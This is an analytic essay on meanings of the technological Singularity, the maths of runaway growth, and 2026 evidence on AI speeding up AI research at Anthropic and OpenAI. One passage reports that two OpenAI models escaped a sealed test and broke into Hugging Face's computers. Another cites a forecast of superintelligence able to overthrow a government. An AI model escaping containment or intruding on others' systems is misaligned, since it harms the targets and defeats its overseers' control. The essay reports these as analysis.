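The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term "Singularity" with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He argued that information technology improves exponentially, and he predicted dates by extrapolating that trend. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* gives his dates as about 2029 for human-level machine intelligence and about 2045 for a merging of human and machine intelligence.

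An exponential curve has no special point, because it rises by the same percentage every year. The date 2045 therefore depends on a threshold that Kurzweil chose. He estimated that the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence when he wrote. If machine power doubled every year, choosing a million instead of a billion would have put the Singularity in about 2035.

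### Three schools that partly conflict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, sorted these ideas into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Each has a core claim and a stronger one:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology builds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when key technologies will arrive |
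| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future much stranger than new gadgets would | The future after such minds exist is completely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Smarter minds can create still smarter ones | The process runs away at the speed of electronics and soon produces superintelligence |

The three core claims can all be true, but the strong claims tend to contradict each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Any prediction about that period contradicts the strong event-horizon claim. This one also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because progress would no longer follow the old trend once machines took over the research.

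Kurzweil's dates show the conflict too. He predicted that the Singularity would come about 16 years after human-level machines, which is far too long if an intelligence explosion runs at the speed of electronics.

The strong event-horizon claim is the hardest to defend. A weak chess player can predict that the computer Deep Blue will win without being able to predict any of its moves, which the claim's supporters say would require playing as well as Deep Blue. A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* argues similarly that animals can't grasp the richness of human behaviour, yet some understand enough of it to survive around people. Superhuman minds could therefore be predictable in some respects even if they baffle us in others.

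Yudkowsky compares the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. The process runs away if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Suppose 100 improvements to an AI system lead to 90 more, those lead to 81, and so on. The chain dies out after 1,000 improvements in total. If the first 100 lead to 110 and those to 121, the chain keeps growing until something else stops it. In the first few rounds, it might be hard to tell whether each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 or 1.1 more.

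### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers, writing in 2010, distinguished a loose sense of "singularity", in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He placed Good's intelligence explosion between them as the core sense, and set out the argument for it in three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
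2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, which he calls AI+.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI far beyond the most intelligent person, or superintelligence.

He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is much more cautious than most forecasts. Each premise also has an exception for what he calls defeaters, such as a war that destroys the necessary industry or a decision not to build the next machine.

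One of his arguments for human-level AI is that the brain is a machine and that people should eventually be able to simulate it. But he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

The step to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not an extendible method, because doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Simulating a brain isn't one either, since a more exact copy of an average brain is still average. Machine learning probably is, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Today's leading models come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger than it would if the first human-level AI had been a copied brain.

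The step to superintelligence also assumes the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, machines 49 generations after the first are more than 100 times as intelligent. Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21%. Good's argument works in the first case but not the second, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't determine which case is real.

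These percentages also make sense only if intelligence has a natural scale. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore gives a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others people care about, such as doing science. Even if programs keep writing better programs without end, they might not get better at settling wars or making people happy.

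Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely thing to prevent an explosion. People might choose not to build AI+, or the machines might not want to build successors.

### When growth reaches infinity

The strict sense has a simple mathematical form. Let x be some measure of technology, and suppose that it grows according to

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here dx/dt is the growth of x per year, k sets the overall pace, and p says how strongly the present level feeds back into growth. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^(p−1), which behaves in three ways:

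- If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as x rises. The measure keeps growing, but more slowly in relative terms.
- If p is exactly 1, the growth rate stays at k, and growth is exponential.
- If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with x, and x reaches infinity at a definite date.

For any p except 1, the solution is

x^(1−p) = x₀^(1−p) + (1−p)·k·t

where x₀ is the starting level and t is the time in years. When p is above 1, the right-hand side shrinks as time passes. It reaches zero, which makes x infinite, at

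t* = x₀^(1−p) ÷ ((p−1)·k)

With k = 0.1 a year and x₀ = 1, all three curves start with growth of 10% a year:

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |

Halfway to the critical date, the curve for p = 2 is only about a fifth above the exponential curve, and almost all of its growth comes in the final year before that date.

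A popular thought experiment, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion, has p = 2. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings therefore take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. If speed rises smoothly instead of in jumps, it becomes infinite even sooner, after about 2.9 years.

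No physical quantity can follow this curve to the end. In the table's example, the first doubling takes five years and each one after that takes half as long as the last, so the 30th would take about 0.3 seconds. If x were the number of computer chips in the world, factories would have to make as many chips in that time as they had made in all of history. Energy and materials are finite, and no signal travels faster than light, so some limit that the equation leaves out would slow the growth long before the critical date.

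The formula must therefore stop working by the point where it gives infinity. But this doesn't prove that growth would stop at a harmless level. Chalmers points out that human brains are unlikely to be near the physical limits, so speed and intelligence could far exceed ours before levelling off.

### What company heads meant in 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on the Relentless podcast on 25 July 2026. He had been more precise in a June 2025 essay where, according to Shivam, he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. He distinguished this from a system updating its own code entirely by itself. If he meant the same thing in July 2026, he was claiming that an intelligence explosion is in its early stages, with people still doing part of the work.

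Elon Musk had been saying much the same since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. In the summer he wrote that AI was "already superhuman at many things" and that "We are in the Singularity". Being superhuman at many things isn't enough under Vinge's definition or Good's. He went further on 22 November, according to a Ticker News item reposted on a web forum (srmanuel, 2026, *Welcome to the Singularity*). In one post he said that "unequivocal super intelligence" had arrived, which would meet Vinge's condition if it were true. In another he welcomed readers to the Singularity because of a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software. That improvement wouldn't be a Singularity in any of the senses above.

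Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". This implies that the singularity hasn't arrived yet, although headlines often group him with Altman and Musk. Shivam reports that Hassabis described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential". Taken literally, this is the case p = 1, which has no critical date and belongs with accelerating change. But Anthropic also says its model Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. That is a claim about the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, so the forecast is stronger than the term suggests.

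| Speaker | Position | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | It has begun | Early intelligence explosion |
| Musk | It has begun | Varies from post to post |
| Hassabis | It is close | An event still to come |
| Amodei | Uses another term | Accelerating change in name, intelligence explosion in substance |

Jensen Huang of Nvidia says that AGI has arrived, but according to The Week he dismissed talk of the Singularity as "made up".

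### The replies

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter answered Altman on 31 July in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They take the Singularity to require machines that repeatedly improve themselves and exceed human intelligence, and they argue that OpenAI's systems do neither. Days before Altman spoke, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Riemer and Peter point out that the break-in didn't change the models' fixed weights, so the models learned nothing from it.

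The fixed weights are a weaker objection than they seem, because Good's machine can design a successor instead of changing itself. A company could produce an intelligence explosion with models whose weights never changed after release, as long as each model did the work of creating the next. The stronger objection is that people still direct that work. Axios agrees that people choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

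Riemer and Peter also reject the idea of machines surpassing people, because there is "no single ladder" that both are climbing, and they cite AI's uneven abilities as evidence. This is a good objection to any claim that rests on one overall measure of intelligence. It doesn't apply to Chalmers's second version of the argument, which needs only a particular ability, such as programming, that amplifies itself.

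The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that nobody may be able to tell exactly when the Singularity begins. Similarly, everything still looks normal to someone falling into a black hole as they cross its event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. If the comparison holds, a feeling that nothing has changed is not evidence against Altman's claim, though his sense of being "in" the Singularity is not evidence for it either. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, accepts that a gentler kind of singularity may be under way but sees no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control.

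### What each meaning would require

| Meaning | What an observer should see | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | A named measure, such as computing power per dollar, that grows exponentially for decades | One year of fast progress |
| Event horizon | Minds beyond the best people in nearly every field, and expert forecasts that become no better than guesses | One result that surprised the experts |
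| Intelligence explosion | AI that designs better AI, with gains that don't shrink from one generation to the next and that extra staff or money can't explain | AI that writes code for projects people direct |
| Strict mathematical sense | A growth rate that keeps rising with the level reached | A steep curve |

If the Singularity means accelerating change, it makes no sense to say that it began in 2026. According to Yudkowsky's summary of this view, change has been speeding up for at least 5,000 years, and a smooth exponential curve has no starting point.

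The event-horizon meaning is testable if forecasters write down their predictions. Each January, a panel could give probabilities for 100 events in the coming year, to be compared with forecasts that assume every trend will continue. If the panel had usually been more accurate than those simple forecasts but no longer was, the future would have become harder to foresee. A war or a financial crash could have the same effect, so the test also needs evidence that superhuman minds were the cause.

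Vinge's early symptoms of the Singularity included automation taking over higher and higher levels of work, and new ideas spreading in months instead of decades. Ordinary technical progress could produce both, so neither is strong evidence. He also described a more useful sign that the Singularity was not coming. In that case, hardware improvements would level off because people couldn't automate the increasingly complex design work, which would show directly that the feedback loop was broken.

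The first place to look for an intelligence explosion is software. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. AI will probably automate software improvement first, and that loop has the shortest delays because training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory. An explosion could therefore be well under way in software while chip production looked normal.

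The strict sense is the hardest to confirm, because a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date can look exponential for a long time. With the same k and starting level as in the table, p = 1.1 gives a critical date 100 years away. After ten years, x would be 2.87, compared with 2.72 under exponential growth. Even an observer who knew the starting growth rate exactly would need ten years of data and a measure accurate to within about 5% to tell the two apart.

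## Testing whether progress is feeding on itself

An AGI would set off an intelligence explosion only if three further premises hold:

1. AI can do AI research, or so much of it that people no longer set the pace.
2. More research produces better AI.
3. The returns to research don't fall so fast that each improvement takes longer than the one before.

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, since research has been improving AI for decades. The first and third are unresolved, and people often treat evidence for the first as if it settled the third.

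### The returns parameter

Suppose AI capability is proportional to R^r, where R is all the research done so far and r is the returns parameter. Doubling the research doubles capability if r is 1, but raises it by only 41% if r is 0.5.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its capability. Going from 2 units of research to 4 takes twice as much work as going from 1 to 2, but by then the AI works 2^r times as fast. Each doubling of research therefore takes

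2 ÷ 2^r = 2^(1−r)

times as long as the last. That factor is 0.71 when r is 1.5 and 1.41 when r is 0.5. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones go like this:

| Doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
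| Fifth | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |

If r is 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so some physical limit would have to apply before then, as with any growth equation whose exponent is above 1. If r is 0.5, progress slows down even though AI does all the research and keeps improving, so fully automating AI research is not enough to cause an explosion.

Researchers estimate r by dividing the number of times software efficiency has doubled by the number of times the cumulative research behind it has doubled. If efficiency doubled five times while research doubled four times, r is 1.25. In a 2025 model for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would take 87% as long as the one before.

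There is good reason to think such estimates are too high, because past gains in software came while companies were also training ever larger models, and some techniques help only at large scale. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that progress in algorithms might be half as fast if the computing power used for training stayed constant, which would halve r. The middle estimate would drop to 0.6, and each doubling would take 32% longer than the last. If every proportional step in the original range of 0.4 to 3.6 is equally likely, halving r lowers the chance that it is above 1 from 58% to 27%, and neither figure is enough to rule an explosion in or out.

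### How much research the laboratories have automated

Anthropic grades AI involvement in its own research using a scale that Epoch AI devised, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked at either AL3 or AL4 on more than 90% of the research and development in August, and none of it was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* summarises these figures.

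Doing a share of the work doesn't mean contributing the same share of the progress. Anthropic worked out its percentages from internal records such as Slack messages, and the 26% could consist mostly of routine jobs. Counting output has the same weakness. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

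OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a November follow-up, it estimated that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

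The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Two of the figures below come from the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
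| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

Part of the improvement since March could come from people learning which tasks to hand over. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models got better. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's specialists in safety and in the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Specialists in the first stage said they had developed some solutions with Codex, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain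 mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

So the first premise is partly true. Forethought proposes parity as the milestone for the start of an explosion, meaning the point at which a company would make as much research progress with only its AI as with only its human researchers. A company whose people still come up with nearly all the main ideas probably hasn't reached parity, though an outsider can't tell how far off it is.

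### An outside measurement at Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that also measures task length, has made the most thorough independent attempt to measure the speed-up. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

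The main evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the index did underrate the earlier models, some of the 1.9 isn't a real acceleration.

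METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. It is confident that Anthropic didn't achieve the speed-up by increasing training compute faster than before. If the 80% estimate is right, AI's own effect is smaller than the headline figure suggests. Suppose the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise. The pace without AI would have been 1.18, so AI would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast.

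Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. The acceleration is also clear only when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at the model called Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

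### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each contributed half of the old pace and compute keeps growing as before, software progress has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5 to double the total. That is a threefold increase. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses two to three.
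2. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing is fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour. A speed-up of two to three then needs four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so holding the new pace takes still more. Cotra's rough answer is ten.

She means that each researcher would do ten days of work every day. That would help more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them, because people on a large team duplicate work and wait for each other.

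The answer depends heavily on the starting figures. With METR's 1.9 and 80% instead of a clean doubling, the same steps give a software speed-up of about two and a labour speed-up of about four, before allowing for harder discoveries.

Cotra's figure matches what Anthropic's staff report. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before. But such self-reports can be very wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers using far weaker tools than today's believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, it objected to the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

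OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their frontier coding agents for three months, a question whose answer is harder to exaggerate. The median answer was 40% of their team. If six people with the agents are worth ten without, the agents make each person only about 1.7 times as productive. The figure of 12 comes from a different company, and some of OpenAI's researchers may have assumed they could fall back on older agents. Still, the two figures are far enough apart that neither is strong evidence on its own.

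Even a firm figure of ten wouldn't establish an explosion, because a better tool can raise the pace of research only once. If progress were feeding on itself, the pace would keep rising, for example from two to three to five times the old rate, while computing power grew no faster than before.

### What the Epoch index shows

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its public index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The rise was close to a straight line until the summer of 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, well above it. Splitting the period into three gains of similar size makes the change easier to see:

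| From | To | Gain | Time taken | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, 136.6 (September 2024) | GPT-5, 150.0 (August 2025) | 13.4 | 11 months | 15 |
| GPT-5, 150.0 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 (June 2026) | 12.5 | 10 months | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5, 162.5 (June 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 (November 2026) | 11.5 | 5 months | 27 |

The last row shows a faster rate, but it covers only one interval, which ends at a record score. Scores also change after publication. Epoch listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 when OpenAI released it and at 169 by November. If Claude Fable 5's score has also risen by 3 points, the rate in the last row is about 20 points a year.

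OpenAI's own measurements show much less acceleration. On its internal version of the index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's long-run rate of 14. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so it is harder to treat Anthropic's 1.9 as the normal effect of automating research.

The index can also rise faster without feedback, for example if people invent a new training method without help from AI. Models without long reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so the index had already sped up once. Epoch AI notes that this earlier acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and the laboratories' growing use of reinforcement learning.

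The index also doesn't measure ability in fixed units. Like an IQ scale, it ranks test-takers, and the distance between two scores depends on the statistical model used to compute them. In the formula for r, capability has to mean the speed at which AI does research. Nobody knows how many index points correspond to a doubling of that speed, so the index can't be converted into a value of r.

### Growth, spending and revenue

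Economic figures are of little help so far. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that AI infrastructure made up most of American economic growth at the end of 2025. But building a data centre adds to that year's GDP even if its models never make anyone more productive, so this growth reflects what investors expect AI to do rather than what it has done. Halperin found that interest rates barely moved when OpenAI released Astra.

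If progress has doubled, it is puzzling that AI companies' revenue growth is slowing, a question discussed in the interview that Mowshowitz summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. One possible explanation is that the models responsible for the acceleration at Anthropic are unreleased, so customers haven't been able to pay for them. Firms also need time to reorganise. Axios points out that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life. Flat productivity figures in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence against an explosion in software, but strong evidence against a claim that the economy has already been transformed.

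### Limited computing power and slow experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In Cotra's model, 100 times as much labour with the same number of chips gives only ten times the progress. If some experiments can't be shortened or skipped, the gain is smaller.

Computing power already seems to limit research at OpenAI. In August the company restricted experiments with Astra for security reasons, and the number of chips allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59% within a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting.

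Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts an early explosion mainly for this reason. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he says an explosion in software alone requires AI to become many orders of magnitude more efficient at using a fixed stock of chips and data before the gains run out. He doesn't think the evidence for that is good enough.

The main reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. An AI that predicts which of 50 ideas will work needs to test only a few of them. METR also reported finding no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. That finding would be important if others could check it, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

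### Scarce data

Forethought's September essay accepts that today's models need enormous amounts of data and that little exists for most jobs. It argues that this would slow an explosion but not stop it, because companies would first use today's learning methods to automate AI research rather than the whole economy. They would do this inside a data centre, where the task and its results are close at hand, and have the resulting AI invent a method that learns from as few examples as a person does. Gathering those examples from each profession might then take months.

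The essay takes two obstacles along the way seriously:

- **The human ceiling.** Companies now improve their data largely by extracting what people already know, for instance by paying bankers to build financial models. Once AI is better than the best experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist.
- **The paradigm tax.** Current models understand today's methods because they have read millions of human-written posts and programs about them. When AI invents a new method, no such library exists, and a handful of AI-written papers won't replace it.

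The argument that neither stops an explosion rests on the formula for r. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as long, the sequence 12, 8.5 and 6 months becomes 18, 12.7 and 9 months, and each step still takes 0.71 times as long as the last. The argument works if that multiplier stays the same. If it grows by more than 41% with each doubling, progress stops accelerating, even with r at 1.5. Forethought expects the obstacles to be about equally large at every stage, but nobody has yet had to make good training data far above human level in most fields.

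Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks the plan fails at an earlier point. He argues that getting good at most things requires practice in the real world. The internet has plenty of advice about negotiating a deal but hardly any complete records of people doing it. Training on that advice is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. More efficient learning doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist.

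He thinks simulations won't supply them either, because whether a product is good depends on what millions of customers want, and that information doesn't exist until somebody tries to sell it. An isolated AI would therefore get better at its own tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Reed cites a software-engineering benchmark on which the maintainers of real projects would have rejected almost half of the solutions that passed automatic grading.

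Forethought replies that learning methods transfer well, even though trained models do not. The method used to master chess also worked for Go, and the human brain can learn string theory despite having evolved long before it. Reed answers that evolution tested the brain on a wide range of real problems, and that without a similar range, researchers in a data centre would struggle to tell which of two learning methods is better. AI research gives them some real tasks, but only from one profession.

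Both could be right about different things. Reed's argument does little to rule out a fast feedback loop in AI research, where practice is plentiful. It is more relevant to whether that loop would quickly produce a system better than people at running a company or treating patients. His case is strongest for work that depends on other people's reactions and weakest for mathematics and programming, where results since he wrote in May have been extraordinary.

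### Two objections from the history of science

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas get harder to find. His best-known example is the computer chip. By 2014, doubling the number of components on a chip in about two years took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

The chip example shows that research gets harder, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of components per chip doubled about 21 times in the same 43 years, which gives an r of about five. That figure doesn't carry over to AI, because a chip with twice as many components isn't twice as good at designing chips. But falling productivity per researcher is compatible with an explosion, provided that capability rises faster than the difficulty.

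Thorstad also points to bottlenecks and physical limits, and says that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence. That demand is still reasonable, because an r of 0.8 would not lead to an explosion but would look much the same in the first year or two as an r of 1.2, which would.

Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, made a different objection in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). Science already improves itself, because each discovery provides tools for the next, but he thinks its progress has been roughly linear despite exponentially growing effort. He also argues that a mind's achievements depend on its surroundings. Very few people with exceptionally high IQs solve great problems, and most of what anyone can do comes from civilisation's accumulated knowledge and tools.

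Chollet's comparison with science leaves out part of the feedback loop. Past discoveries made scientists more productive, but they didn't produce more scientists within weeks. A company that develops an AI that is better at research can run thousands of copies as soon as it has the chips. Chollet's point about surroundings has held up better, and Reed's argument about practice is in effect a more detailed version of it.

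### Forecasts in November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel publicly changed his mind in the autumn. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

Progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. Critics say that AI proves theorems but doesn't ask deep questions or open new fields. Patel replies that this matters much less in AI research, where a laboratory mainly wants a recipe that trains a better model and doesn't need a theory of why it works. He thinks that trying huge numbers of combinations of known ideas would be enormously valuable in that work, and that researchers could have assembled the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before they did.

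The comparison is imperfect because checking a proof takes little computation, while testing whether a recipe works for a very large model may take weeks on expensive chips. A trick that helps a small model may also fail in a large one.

These are some of the other forecasts:

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Over 50% for AI better than any human expert before 2029; full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
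| Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center | One chance in three of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows development |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | About 20% for AI better than any human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |

Erdil's two figures measure different things, since full automation includes physical work and takes time to spread. In conversation he put the first at 10% to 20%. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo didn't think their disagreement was very large, and that both thought the world needed a plan either way.

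Christiano's reasons overlap with Patel's. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he expects AI to start automating AI research as it has already automated much of mathematics, and its capabilities to improve much faster in the next year or two.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously. Unlike the others, they think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. Their position is compatible with an r above 1, because a laboratory could have far better models every month while hospitals and courts took decades to adopt them.

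These views come from people who write about the subject, not from a survey. But most of the surprises in 2026 have been that progress sped up more than expected. Mowshowitz recalls that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Which meanings of the Singularity the evidence meets

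If "the Singularity" means **accelerating change**, the Epoch index is consistent with it, but two years of data can't establish a trend that is supposed to hold for decades. Longer records, such as the history of computer chips, support it much better, but they give no reason to date its start to 2026.

The evidence doesn't meet the **event horizon** test, which requires minds beyond the best people in nearly every field. In November, no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on any task. Forecasters disagree, giving the same event chances of 20% and 50%, but that doesn't mean nobody can foresee the future.

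AI probably speeds up AI research, perhaps by a factor of 1.6 at Anthropic and apparently by less at OpenAI. This is enough to support Altman's description of a "larval" form of self-improvement. It doesn't show that the process sustains itself, because people still provide most of the main ideas and nobody has shown that r is above 1.

**The strict mathematical sense**&nbsp; We can't yet tell from the evidence whether the growth rate will keep rising or has risen only once. A second measurement like METR's would help. If Anthropic's pace in late 2027 were four times the old rate, with training compute growing no faster than before, a one-off improvement in tools would not explain it well. If the pace were still about double the old rate, despite much better AI researchers, the returns to research would probably be falling too fast for an explosion.
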